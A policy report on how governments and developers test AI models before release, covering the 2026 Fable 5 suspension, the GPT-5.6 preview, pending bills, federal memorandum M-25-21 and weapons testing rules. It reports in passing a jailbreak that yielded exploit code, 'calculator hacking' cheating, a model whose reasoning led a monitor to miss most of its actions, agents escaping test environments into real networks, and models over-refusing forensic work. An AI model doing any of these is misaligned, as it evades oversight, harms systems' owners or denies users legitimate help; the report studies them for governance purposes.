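A developer can predict before release how often a model will misbehave, then count how often it does afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI, as they describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted the bad replies, and the same graders later counted the new model's bad replies in real use.

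Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, when the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. But on the measure the team had chosen in advance, its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst miss was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, where it predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

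Publishing such misses would show a regulator how far to trust the next forecast. The method suits common malfunctions better than rare attacks. If a dangerous request comes up once in ten million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. Independent evaluators also generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI concedes. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats gave weaker but still informative predictions.

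Incidents can provide evidence about the rare cases. After each one, the developer should ask which test ought to have predicted it and what that test showed. Anthropic has added simulations of its incidents to its standard checks before release. It also ran a monitor on the old records, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

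A simulation of a known incident loses its value if the developer trains the next model to pass it. OpenAI finished training Astra before building two of its tests of whether the model respects restrictions, so Astra can't have been trained to pass them, but its successors could be. A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a test exaggerated the danger. GPT-5.5 came out without causing a cyber catastrophe, but that could be because its filters worked, defenders made repairs quickly, or attackers hadn't yet learned to use it.

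Trials with human users measure how much models help novices, which benchmarks don't measure directly. Expert judgement is a poor substitute, since specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of Hong's participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. A government would have to run such trials outside the 30-day review, perhaps once a year, and run the benchmarks on the same models. If scores rose steeply from one trial to the next while the participants did no better, the benchmarks would be measuring something other than help to novices. Future trials should also record partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did. They found that people with models got further at 21 of 22 steps, which the completion rates alone would not have shown.

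Tests also need an expiry date. In June, Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the new benchmarks that could still distinguish between the best models, and by September Astra had scored 100% on it. A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models before any of them reaches 100%, because some of its questions may be faulty. OpenAI has already dropped two tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, because recent models nearly always pass them.

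A directive could make each test lapse after six months unless the office in charge shows that the test still separates models and fits recent incidents. That deadline could come sooner if any model scores above 90%. When the office replaces a test, it should run the old and new tests side by side for a while so that it can compare models tested before and after the change. Executive Order 14409 directs the departments to "maintain" their classified benchmarking process but sets no date for replacing any of its tasks.

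## Deciding on release once the tests are done

Suppose a review finds that Heron's filters stop blunt requests but not disguised ones, and that the model can take over most of the mock hospital network. Someone then has to decide whether the public may use Heron. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five decisions, each with written reasons that refer to published standards. The table applies these decisions to Heron.

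| Decision | When it fits | What the directive has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Heron meets the release criterion | Which version the decision covers, and which changes would reopen it |
| Proceed with conditions | The company can control a known danger | What the conditions are, who checks them and when they lapse |
| Limit access | Defenders need Heron, but its safeguards are unproven | Who qualifies, and what would open access to everyone else |
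| Delay | A particular piece of evidence is missing | What the evidence is, and how long the company must wait |
| Prohibit | Heron is dangerous and no available safeguard is enough | Which law allows the ban, and what would end it |

If officials can only approve or ban a model, they must either approve it with a known fault or ban it over one that the company could fix in a week. Delaying the release or limiting access avoids this, but officials can misuse both options. A delay with no end date amounts to a ban that nobody has to justify, and limited access without criteria lets officials favour some organisations over others. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican National Committee getting a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" while its Democratic counterpart does not. It cites no such case, but no published rule would prevent one.

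### Clocks, reasons and appeals

Suppose the ministry has 30 days to decide on Heron. If the 30 days start when the company first makes contact, the company could hand over an early version and leave the ministry two days with the final one. If they start when the ministry declares the submission complete, a slow ministry could keep delaying the start by asking for more documents. A directive could list what the company must supply, give the ministry five days to name anything missing, and start the 30 days if the ministry names nothing.

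Some events justify an extension, such as a change to the model or a sign of danger that testers need longer to investigate. Each extension needs a fixed length and a stated reason, because otherwise the time limit has no effect.

US merger law has worked this way since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can ask for more information, which normally extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply it. If officials do nothing by then, the companies may merge, and an agency that still objects has to go to court.

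With written reasons, a company knows what to fix and a court has something to examine. De Mooy would allow only narrow redactions for national security. For example, the ministry could tell Heron's developer that disguised requests get past its filters, but withhold the wording that got through.

De Mooy would also let a company appeal to a different government authority. Another agency may have the expertise to decide within days, though it answers to the same president. A court is more independent but usually slower. A developer may replace its model within months, so whether the model stays on sale during the appeal can matter more than the outcome of the appeal.

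Executive Order 14409 sets the 30-day maximum but includes none of these other rules. The first disputes arose within weeks of its signing, and officials had to improvise.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

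On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an export-control directive. It ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on its own staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

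On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these organisations as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

#### The evidence on each side

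The directive gave no details of the national security concern. On the day it arrived, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's first statement mentioned the flaws but not the exploit code.

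Anthropic defended the model on three grounds:

- The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had joined its own staff in attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks.
- Weaker models could do the same things. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.
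- The technique had reached only the outer edge of the safeguards. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and says the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work of that kind.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it is less useful for judging what else a similar technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. An official who read the report on 12 June could reasonably have wanted a few days to find out how much the bypass could unlock, though this wasn't the reason stated in the directive.

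Anthropic objected to recalling a model over one narrow bypass, saying that if the government treated every company this way, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That would be true if, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

#### What changed by 30 June

Anthropic trained a new filter aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the filter blocks that specific technique in "over 99%" of cases, a figure that doesn't cover jailbreaks or cyber misuse in general. Anthropic adds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. This claim is important because a persistent attacker would soon get past a filter that missed 1% of attempts. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

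When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. But Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so for the tasks in Amazon's report, the fix may mainly have changed which model helps the user.

CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's summary includes no scores or description of the tests. If the summary is accurate, the suspension is harder to explain, because the old safeguards were in place when the government acted.

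Anthropic announced four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- Give government partners early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the evaluators.
- Quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share new safeguards for testing and join the government's cybersecurity clearinghouse.
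- Set up teams for joint research and supply a significant amount of computing power.
- Work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of this continued existing work. Anthropic did not describe any of it as a condition for lifting the controls, but without a published decision, outsiders can't tell whether it was a condition or an offer. The five Democratic senators raised this problem in their letter of 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), asking what legal authority officials have to require changes to a model when refusing might lead to an export control, and how the government records such changes. They also asked for the criteria for imposing, narrowing or lifting restrictions.

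No release criterion was public at any stage. Commerce published neither a maximum failure rate for the safeguards nor a list of required changes. A scale for jailbreak severity that Anthropic has begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others could help. It rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could obtain it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. The proposal doesn't include a score at which a government should suspend a model.

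### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model. The request came from two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

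On 26 June, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), officials decided on customers case by case, and the criteria were unclear. The administration reportedly believed that a staggered launch would let intelligence agencies spot threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

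Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls the preview a "short-term step" and argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. On 8 July the administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Officials had said they supported a broad release unless further testing raised concerns, but they did not publish the test results or say what kind of concern would have stopped it.

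The order's 30-day review period doesn't fit these events well. OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month before 26 June. If that month counted as the review, the government restricted the model after the review period had ended, during the partner stage, for which the order sets no time limit. If it didn't count, nobody has explained when a review starts.

### Does this amount to a licence?

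A licence is permission that the law requires before someone may act. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the administration calls its framework voluntary. The administration cited separate national security powers for the directive to Anthropic. By its account, Anthropic received a lawful order about exports, while another company agreed to a request.

The Center for American Progress replies that companies learn from what happens to their competitors. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government shut down Anthropic's models, and the "green light" of 8 July made government approval look like a normal part of a launch. It argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though it accepts that no single step did. It also distrusts this administration, which was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the Defense Department's attempt to label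 the company a "supply chain risk".

Critics on the right reached much the same conclusion. On the day of OpenAI's preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that it might be worse than an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Londoño dislikes FDA-style approval but points out that such an agency would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals.

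Londoño also expects the government to retaliate against companies that refuse its tests. The Fable case is poor evidence for this, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before launch, and that cooperation did not protect it. Londoño writes that Anthropic claimed to have been assured that the model was safe, but in its statement of 12 June the company claims only that the government took part in the testing.

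Just Security's commentary, published before the Fable suspension, attributes the companies' cooperation more to self-interest than to fear. By joining a voluntary scheme, the leading developers gain some of the government's legitimacy and help write rules that smaller competitors must follow. The commentary also warns that the government and a developer might restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely. This didn't happen in the first case, GPT-5.6, where the restriction lasted 13 days and OpenAI publicly complained about it. A company with more to gain from exclusivity might behave differently.

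The events of June and July were closer to a veto than to licensing. The government showed that it could stop a model within hours, but no published rule required a developer to wait for permission or protected the model from intervention afterwards. Developers can plan for a licensing system more easily because it has an application, criteria and a decision, and a company that meets the criteria can expect approval.

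The legal difference still matters because OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, and the government would then have needed another power to stop the launch. Export controls are a strong one because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review. A company that receives an export control order therefore has few grounds for a lawsuit apart from the Constitution.

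Only Congress could create a true licensing system. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think a well-drafted approval law would probably survive a free speech challenge. They also advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, since a person usually needs an entitlement before claiming that the government took it away unfairly.

The Center for American Progress, Londoño, the five senators and Anthropic all want Congress to set the rules by statute. In its statement on the day of the suspension, Anthropic even supported letting the government block unsafe models, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

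### The case for acting fast

Suppose someone proves on a Friday evening that Heron, which 100 million people have access to, can shut down hospital systems for anyone who asks. If the ministry must hold a hearing before it acts, patients may die over the weekend. An official with wide discretion can act immediately, and can also respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules.

Several critics of the June suspension accept some version of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The senators want the government to be able to "act quickly when genuine risks arise". Mark and Scher support approval rules but fear that ordinary agency procedure is too slow for AI.

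A mistaken suspension also does harm. Anthropic's statement described a model used by hundreds of millions of people, some of whom had built it into their work. The senators fear that customers will switch to Chinese models that Washington can't turn off. As evidence, they cite a Chinese laboratory whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, though that reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. Their other example concerns the safeguards that developers add to satisfy officials. After the July attack on Hugging Face, the platform had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the forensic work.

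The government can act quickly without secrecy or an open-ended order. A statute could let an official suspend a model immediately for seven days. The official would have to give written reasons within 48 hours and get a court's approval for any longer suspension. Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to explain its decision by 14 June and get a judge's approval by 19 June to extend the suspension. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to override the president.

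### When the time runs out

De Mooy would set a maximum review period and let the developer release the model when that period ends. A government that wanted more time would have to name a legal power and give its reasons. The agency would then bear the consequences of its own delay, which gives it an incentive to hire enough testers.

If models are released by default when the review deadline passes, a harmful model may be released before its review is finished. Suppose an agency reviews 50 models a year, two of which are dangerous, and fails to finish 10% of its reviews on time. If the unfinished reviews are a random selection, release by default would let out an average of 0.2 dangerous models a year, or one every five years. Blocking release by default would instead delay an average of 4.8 safe models a year.

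But reviews of dangerous models probably run over more often, since these models are likely to raise more questions and take longer to test. If 40% of their reviews run over, default release lets out an average of 0.8 dangerous models a year, four times as many as if overruns were random. A developer could also make an overrun more likely by answering questions slowly, so the clock should stop while the agency waits for a reply.

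The default can also depend on whether the developer could undo the release. If Heron stays on the company's servers, the government can order a suspension after the deadline, so release by default risks the harm done before the suspension. For an open model, a government could reasonably require explicit approval before the developer publishes the weights, because the developer can't recall them afterwards.

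### Powers in the EU and China

The EU also lets a model go on sale without prior approval, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce developers' duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

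The AI Act's procedure comes from EU product-safety law. Before acting, the Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, although it can skip this step in an emergency. It must also state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company how to challenge it, which the company can do in the EU's courts. A Commission official who received Amazon's report could therefore have acted quickly, but could not have done so with a letter that gave no specifics.

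The Commission may soon make its first real use of these powers. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent entered a real company's network, while the companies could reply that they never meant to test anything there.

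China's filing requirement is closer to advance approval. Under the 2023 rules for generative AI, providers file through an older procedure written for recommendation algorithms. The authorities have 30 working days to register a complete filing or explain what is missing from an incomplete one. The older rules let a company file shortly after launch, but providers of public chatbots generally complete the process before launch. A provider such as the company behind Lantern knows the pass marks for its own assessment, whereas Anthropic did not have that information in June. The provider is less sure what happens if officials object to a complete filing, because the rules on giving reasons cover only missing documents.

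### The bills before Congress

None of the American proposals had become law by early December 2026. The table shows how far each had got.

| Proposal | Main provision on unsafe models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed outside evaluators assess models for catastrophic risk | In the House since July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Introduced in July 2026 |
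| Senate negotiators' draft | Government could block certain models; companies could sue | No published text; talks had stalled by late September |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model | Not introduced; Anthropic is revising part of it |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act. It grew out of a discussion draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the bill number. Representative Ted Lieu is a sponsor of the kill-switch bill (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). That bill deals with emergencies, so it would not by itself create a routine decision before release.

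John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led the Senate talks. Their draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). They disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September it was unclear whether they could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

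#### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill on 16 October. The bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

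Commerce would have to make its case to a federal judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) relays an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

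The June suspension of Fable would almost certainly have failed this test, because flaws that weaker models could also find are not evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic may have wanted this result, since Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. But requiring the catastrophe to be "imminent" could also prevent the government from stopping the release of a dangerous model. Before release, nobody has used the model in an attack, and the government may have strong evidence of what it can do without knowing who will misuse it or when.

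The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft also differ on who has to go to court. As reported, the Senate draft lets the government block a model first, and the company then has to sue to lift the block. The model stays off the market during the case unless a judge intervenes. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to sue first, so a model already on sale would presumably stay on sale until the judge ruled.

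The bills also differ on evaluators. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to assess models, but the FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to meet set standards and be licensed, while Anthropic's draft would have them certify themselves and register with Commerce. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and the evaluator would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a lenient evaluator could still hope for repeat business. Licensing would help only if the standards measured the quality of the work, and strict standards could leave very few evaluators in a field this new.

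Hashim also criticizes the draft for overriding state laws such as California's SB 53 while never letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Any stricter rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim does say the draft handles company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act. After the backlash, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

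The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that it hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

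## Testing AI systems for the government's own use

The president can stop a federal agency from using an AI system without a new law. Directives on agencies' own systems specify more of the testing procedure than Executive Order 14409 does, and the main one for civilian agencies also specifies what happens to a system that doesn't comply. But the directives leave nearly all the numbers to the agencies.

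The main directive is a memorandum known as M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' budgets and management for the president, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace a Biden administration memorandum. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 still cites M-25-21 as current guidance. The directive doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its testing rules don't apply to intelligence agencies.

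### Which uses are high-impact

Coverage under M-25-21 depends on how an agency uses a system, not on the system's size or capability. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on a person's rights, health, or access to housing, jobs or government services, or on things like critical infrastructure. Using a chatbot to rank job applicants could be high-impact, while using the same chatbot to edit an email would not be. A threshold based on use doesn't become outdated the way one based on training compute does, but it requires officials to judge each use.

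The memorandum lists 15 categories of AI use presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, moving robots that could seriously injure people, and deciding who gets benefits. An official who thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the official. The agency must normally publish a summary. Having a person make the final decision doesn't by itself stop a use from being high-impact.

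### Seven practices and a deadline

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment
2. complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review
3. monitor performance and look for harm after deployment
4. train the people who operate the system
5. provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
6. give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
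7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot when possible.

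The memorandum has no procedure for extending the deadline, but the Chief AI Officer can waive one or more practices for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. However, the officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. Agencies can set stricter rules. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

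### A benefits system goes through the memorandum

A hypothetical agency pays winter heating grants and receives 400,000 applications a year. It buys Tally, a system that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal, and a caseworker then decides. The table lists the numbers that M-25-21 leaves for the agency's officials to set, and the values they chose.

| Point in the memorandum | Number an official must supply | Choice for Tally |
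|---|---|---|
| Whether Tally is "a principal basis" for decisions | How often staff can overrule it before it no longer is | High-impact, since staff overrule it only 4% of the time |
| Pilot of "limited scale and duration" | Applicants and months | 5,000 applicants over three months |
| Testing before deployment | Size of the sample | 2,000 old applications |
| Testing before deployment | Highest acceptable error rates | 6% wrongful refusals, 4% wrongful approvals |
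| Impact assessment | Largest acceptable gap between groups | 5 percentage points |
| Periodic reassessment | Time between assessments | 12 months |
| Monitoring | Cases checked, and the error rate that stops the system | 200 a month; 8% wrongful refusals |
| Human oversight | Least time a caseworker spends on an application | 10 minutes |
| "Timely" human review | Days to answer an appeal | 21 days |

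The vendor won't hand over the model. In that case, M-25-21 lets the agency either send Tally questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and accept the results. The agency chooses to question Tally itself, because a vendor with the test data could train on it. The memorandum encourages agencies to guard against that where practicable, but does not require it.

Experienced caseworkers review the 2,000 old applications again and find that 1,200 of the applicants were eligible. Tally would refuse 60 of them, or 5%, which is within the agency's limit. It would also approve 24 of the 800 who were ineligible, or 3%. If the same proportion of all applicants are eligible, and caseworkers follow every recommendation, the agency will wrongly refuse 12,000 people a year. The original caseworkers refused 84 of the same 1,200 people, or 7%, which would be 16,800 a year. The impact assessment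 has to compare Tally's expected benefits with the existing process, but it doesn't have to show that Tally makes fewer mistakes.

Tally would refuse 12 of the 80 eligible people who applied in Spanish, or 15%, compared with about 4% of other eligible applicants. With only 80 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%. The assessment must cover the risk of unlawful discrimination, but M-25-21 doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or a minimum number of people to test from each. The gap exceeds the agency's own limit, so it has caseworkers handle Spanish applications without Tally.

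The internal reviewer sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk, but can't block the system. The agency also has to find enough staff, since 40 caseworkers each working 1,700 hours a year would have little more than ten minutes per application.

A careless agency could test Tally on 50 applications, set no limit on errors and still report that it had tested the system. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists the fields in agencies' yearly inventories of AI uses. Agencies answer a multiple-choice question about whether they tested a high-impact system before deployment. There is a field for describing the data used in training or evaluation, but none for the sample size, the score or the pass mark.

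OMB could have required each agency to write down its own limits on error rates before testing and publish them with the results. Outsiders could then have compared agencies that do similar work. OMB could hardly have set one limit for all agencies, because their uses of AI range from heating grants to cancer screening.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that OMB's guidance didn't fully address eight of ten selected privacy challenges in using AI (GAO, 2026). Experts also mentioned the lack of standardised performance metrics, according to ExecutiveGov, and GAO recommended more guidance on setting metrics and on evaluating and auditing models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published ten days after the deadline, recommends that agencies collect and apply lessons from past purchases. If agencies did this, another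 agency buying a system like Tally could at least find out which limits had worked.

### What agencies reported in April 2026

Agencies appeared to be at different stages before the deadline. They were supposed to publish plans for complying with M-25-21 by 30 September 2025, and FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, found roughly 20. The plans showed different amounts of progress on high-impact uses.

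For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by April. The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Deployed high-impact uses | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 | Filled in all nine compliance fields; moved four other uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance; said it had paused or ended uses that fell short |
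| NASA | 1 | Reported that safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 | Had not yet met all the requirements; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | None left | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |

The duty to stop seems to have had some effect, since Veterans Affairs withdrew systems and Labor said it had too. But on a plain reading, NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency should have stopped using their remaining high-impact systems or obtained waivers, and FedScoop did not report that either agency had done so.

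Reclassifying a system is an easier way to comply than testing it, because it removes the duty to test. The Energy Department may still have acted properly by correcting an overcautious label, since an office assistant like Copilot is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights.

Agencies used very few waivers. One of them, at the Energy Department, excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The tool didn't need the waiver because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

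A full count of compliant systems wasn't possible in April, because the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no updates. These departments have some of the most sensitive uses, such as Homeland Security's Mobile Fortify app, which lets agents photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. Homeland Security had been working at reduced capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, was unsympathetic to late agencies in general, pointing out that they had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, under the Biden memorandum.

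The missing updates don't prove that these departments skipped the tests. But someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentified couldn't use M-25-21 to find out whether they did, because the memorandum doesn't "create rights or obligations for the public", according to a footnote in the official copy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB can demand the records, and it largely decides whether a missed deadline has consequences.

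### Testing autonomous weapons

The US military has had testing rules for autonomous weapons for much longer. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. That version required "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

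An autonomous weapon, as the directive defines it, can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A new weapon of this kind normally goes through five stages:

1. **Review before development.** Two under secretaries, for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the design. They check that it allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that test plans exist and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
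2. **Hardware and software checks.** Engineers verify and validate the components, with repeated tests of their resistance to cyberattack.
3. **Realistic testing.** Testers try the weapon against an adversary who adapts to it, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. They must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.
4. **Review before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the three officials check the test evidence, the training of operators and a full legal review.
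5. **Retesting after changes.** Any later change must go through appropriate checks to ensure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

The department's retesting rules are unusually specific. Suppose a drone can search, track or attack, and an update lets it automatically return to searching when it loses a target. The update adds no new "operating state", but it changes how the drone moves between states, so the department may have to repeat operational testing of the whole system. A weapon needs both senior reviews again if a change to its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings takes it outside its earlier approval. M-25-21 also mentions significant modifications, but lets each agency write its own procedure for them.

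The directive also separates the builders from some of the testers. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the weapons have met the standards. The director works in the same department as the builders but isn't responsible for delivering the weapons.

### What the weapons directive leaves open

Testing has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as intended, and designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The directive gives no figure for either, but it makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

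To show with 95% confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. Few programmes could afford that many live trials. For retesting software, the directive requires automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, but a simulation may leave out conditions that would confuse the weapon in a real battle.

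The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group, found that the phrase about sufficient confidence appears six times in the 2023 text and nowhere in the original. The group accepts that the new version is stricter in some ways, but also sees it as a road map for getting weapons approved.

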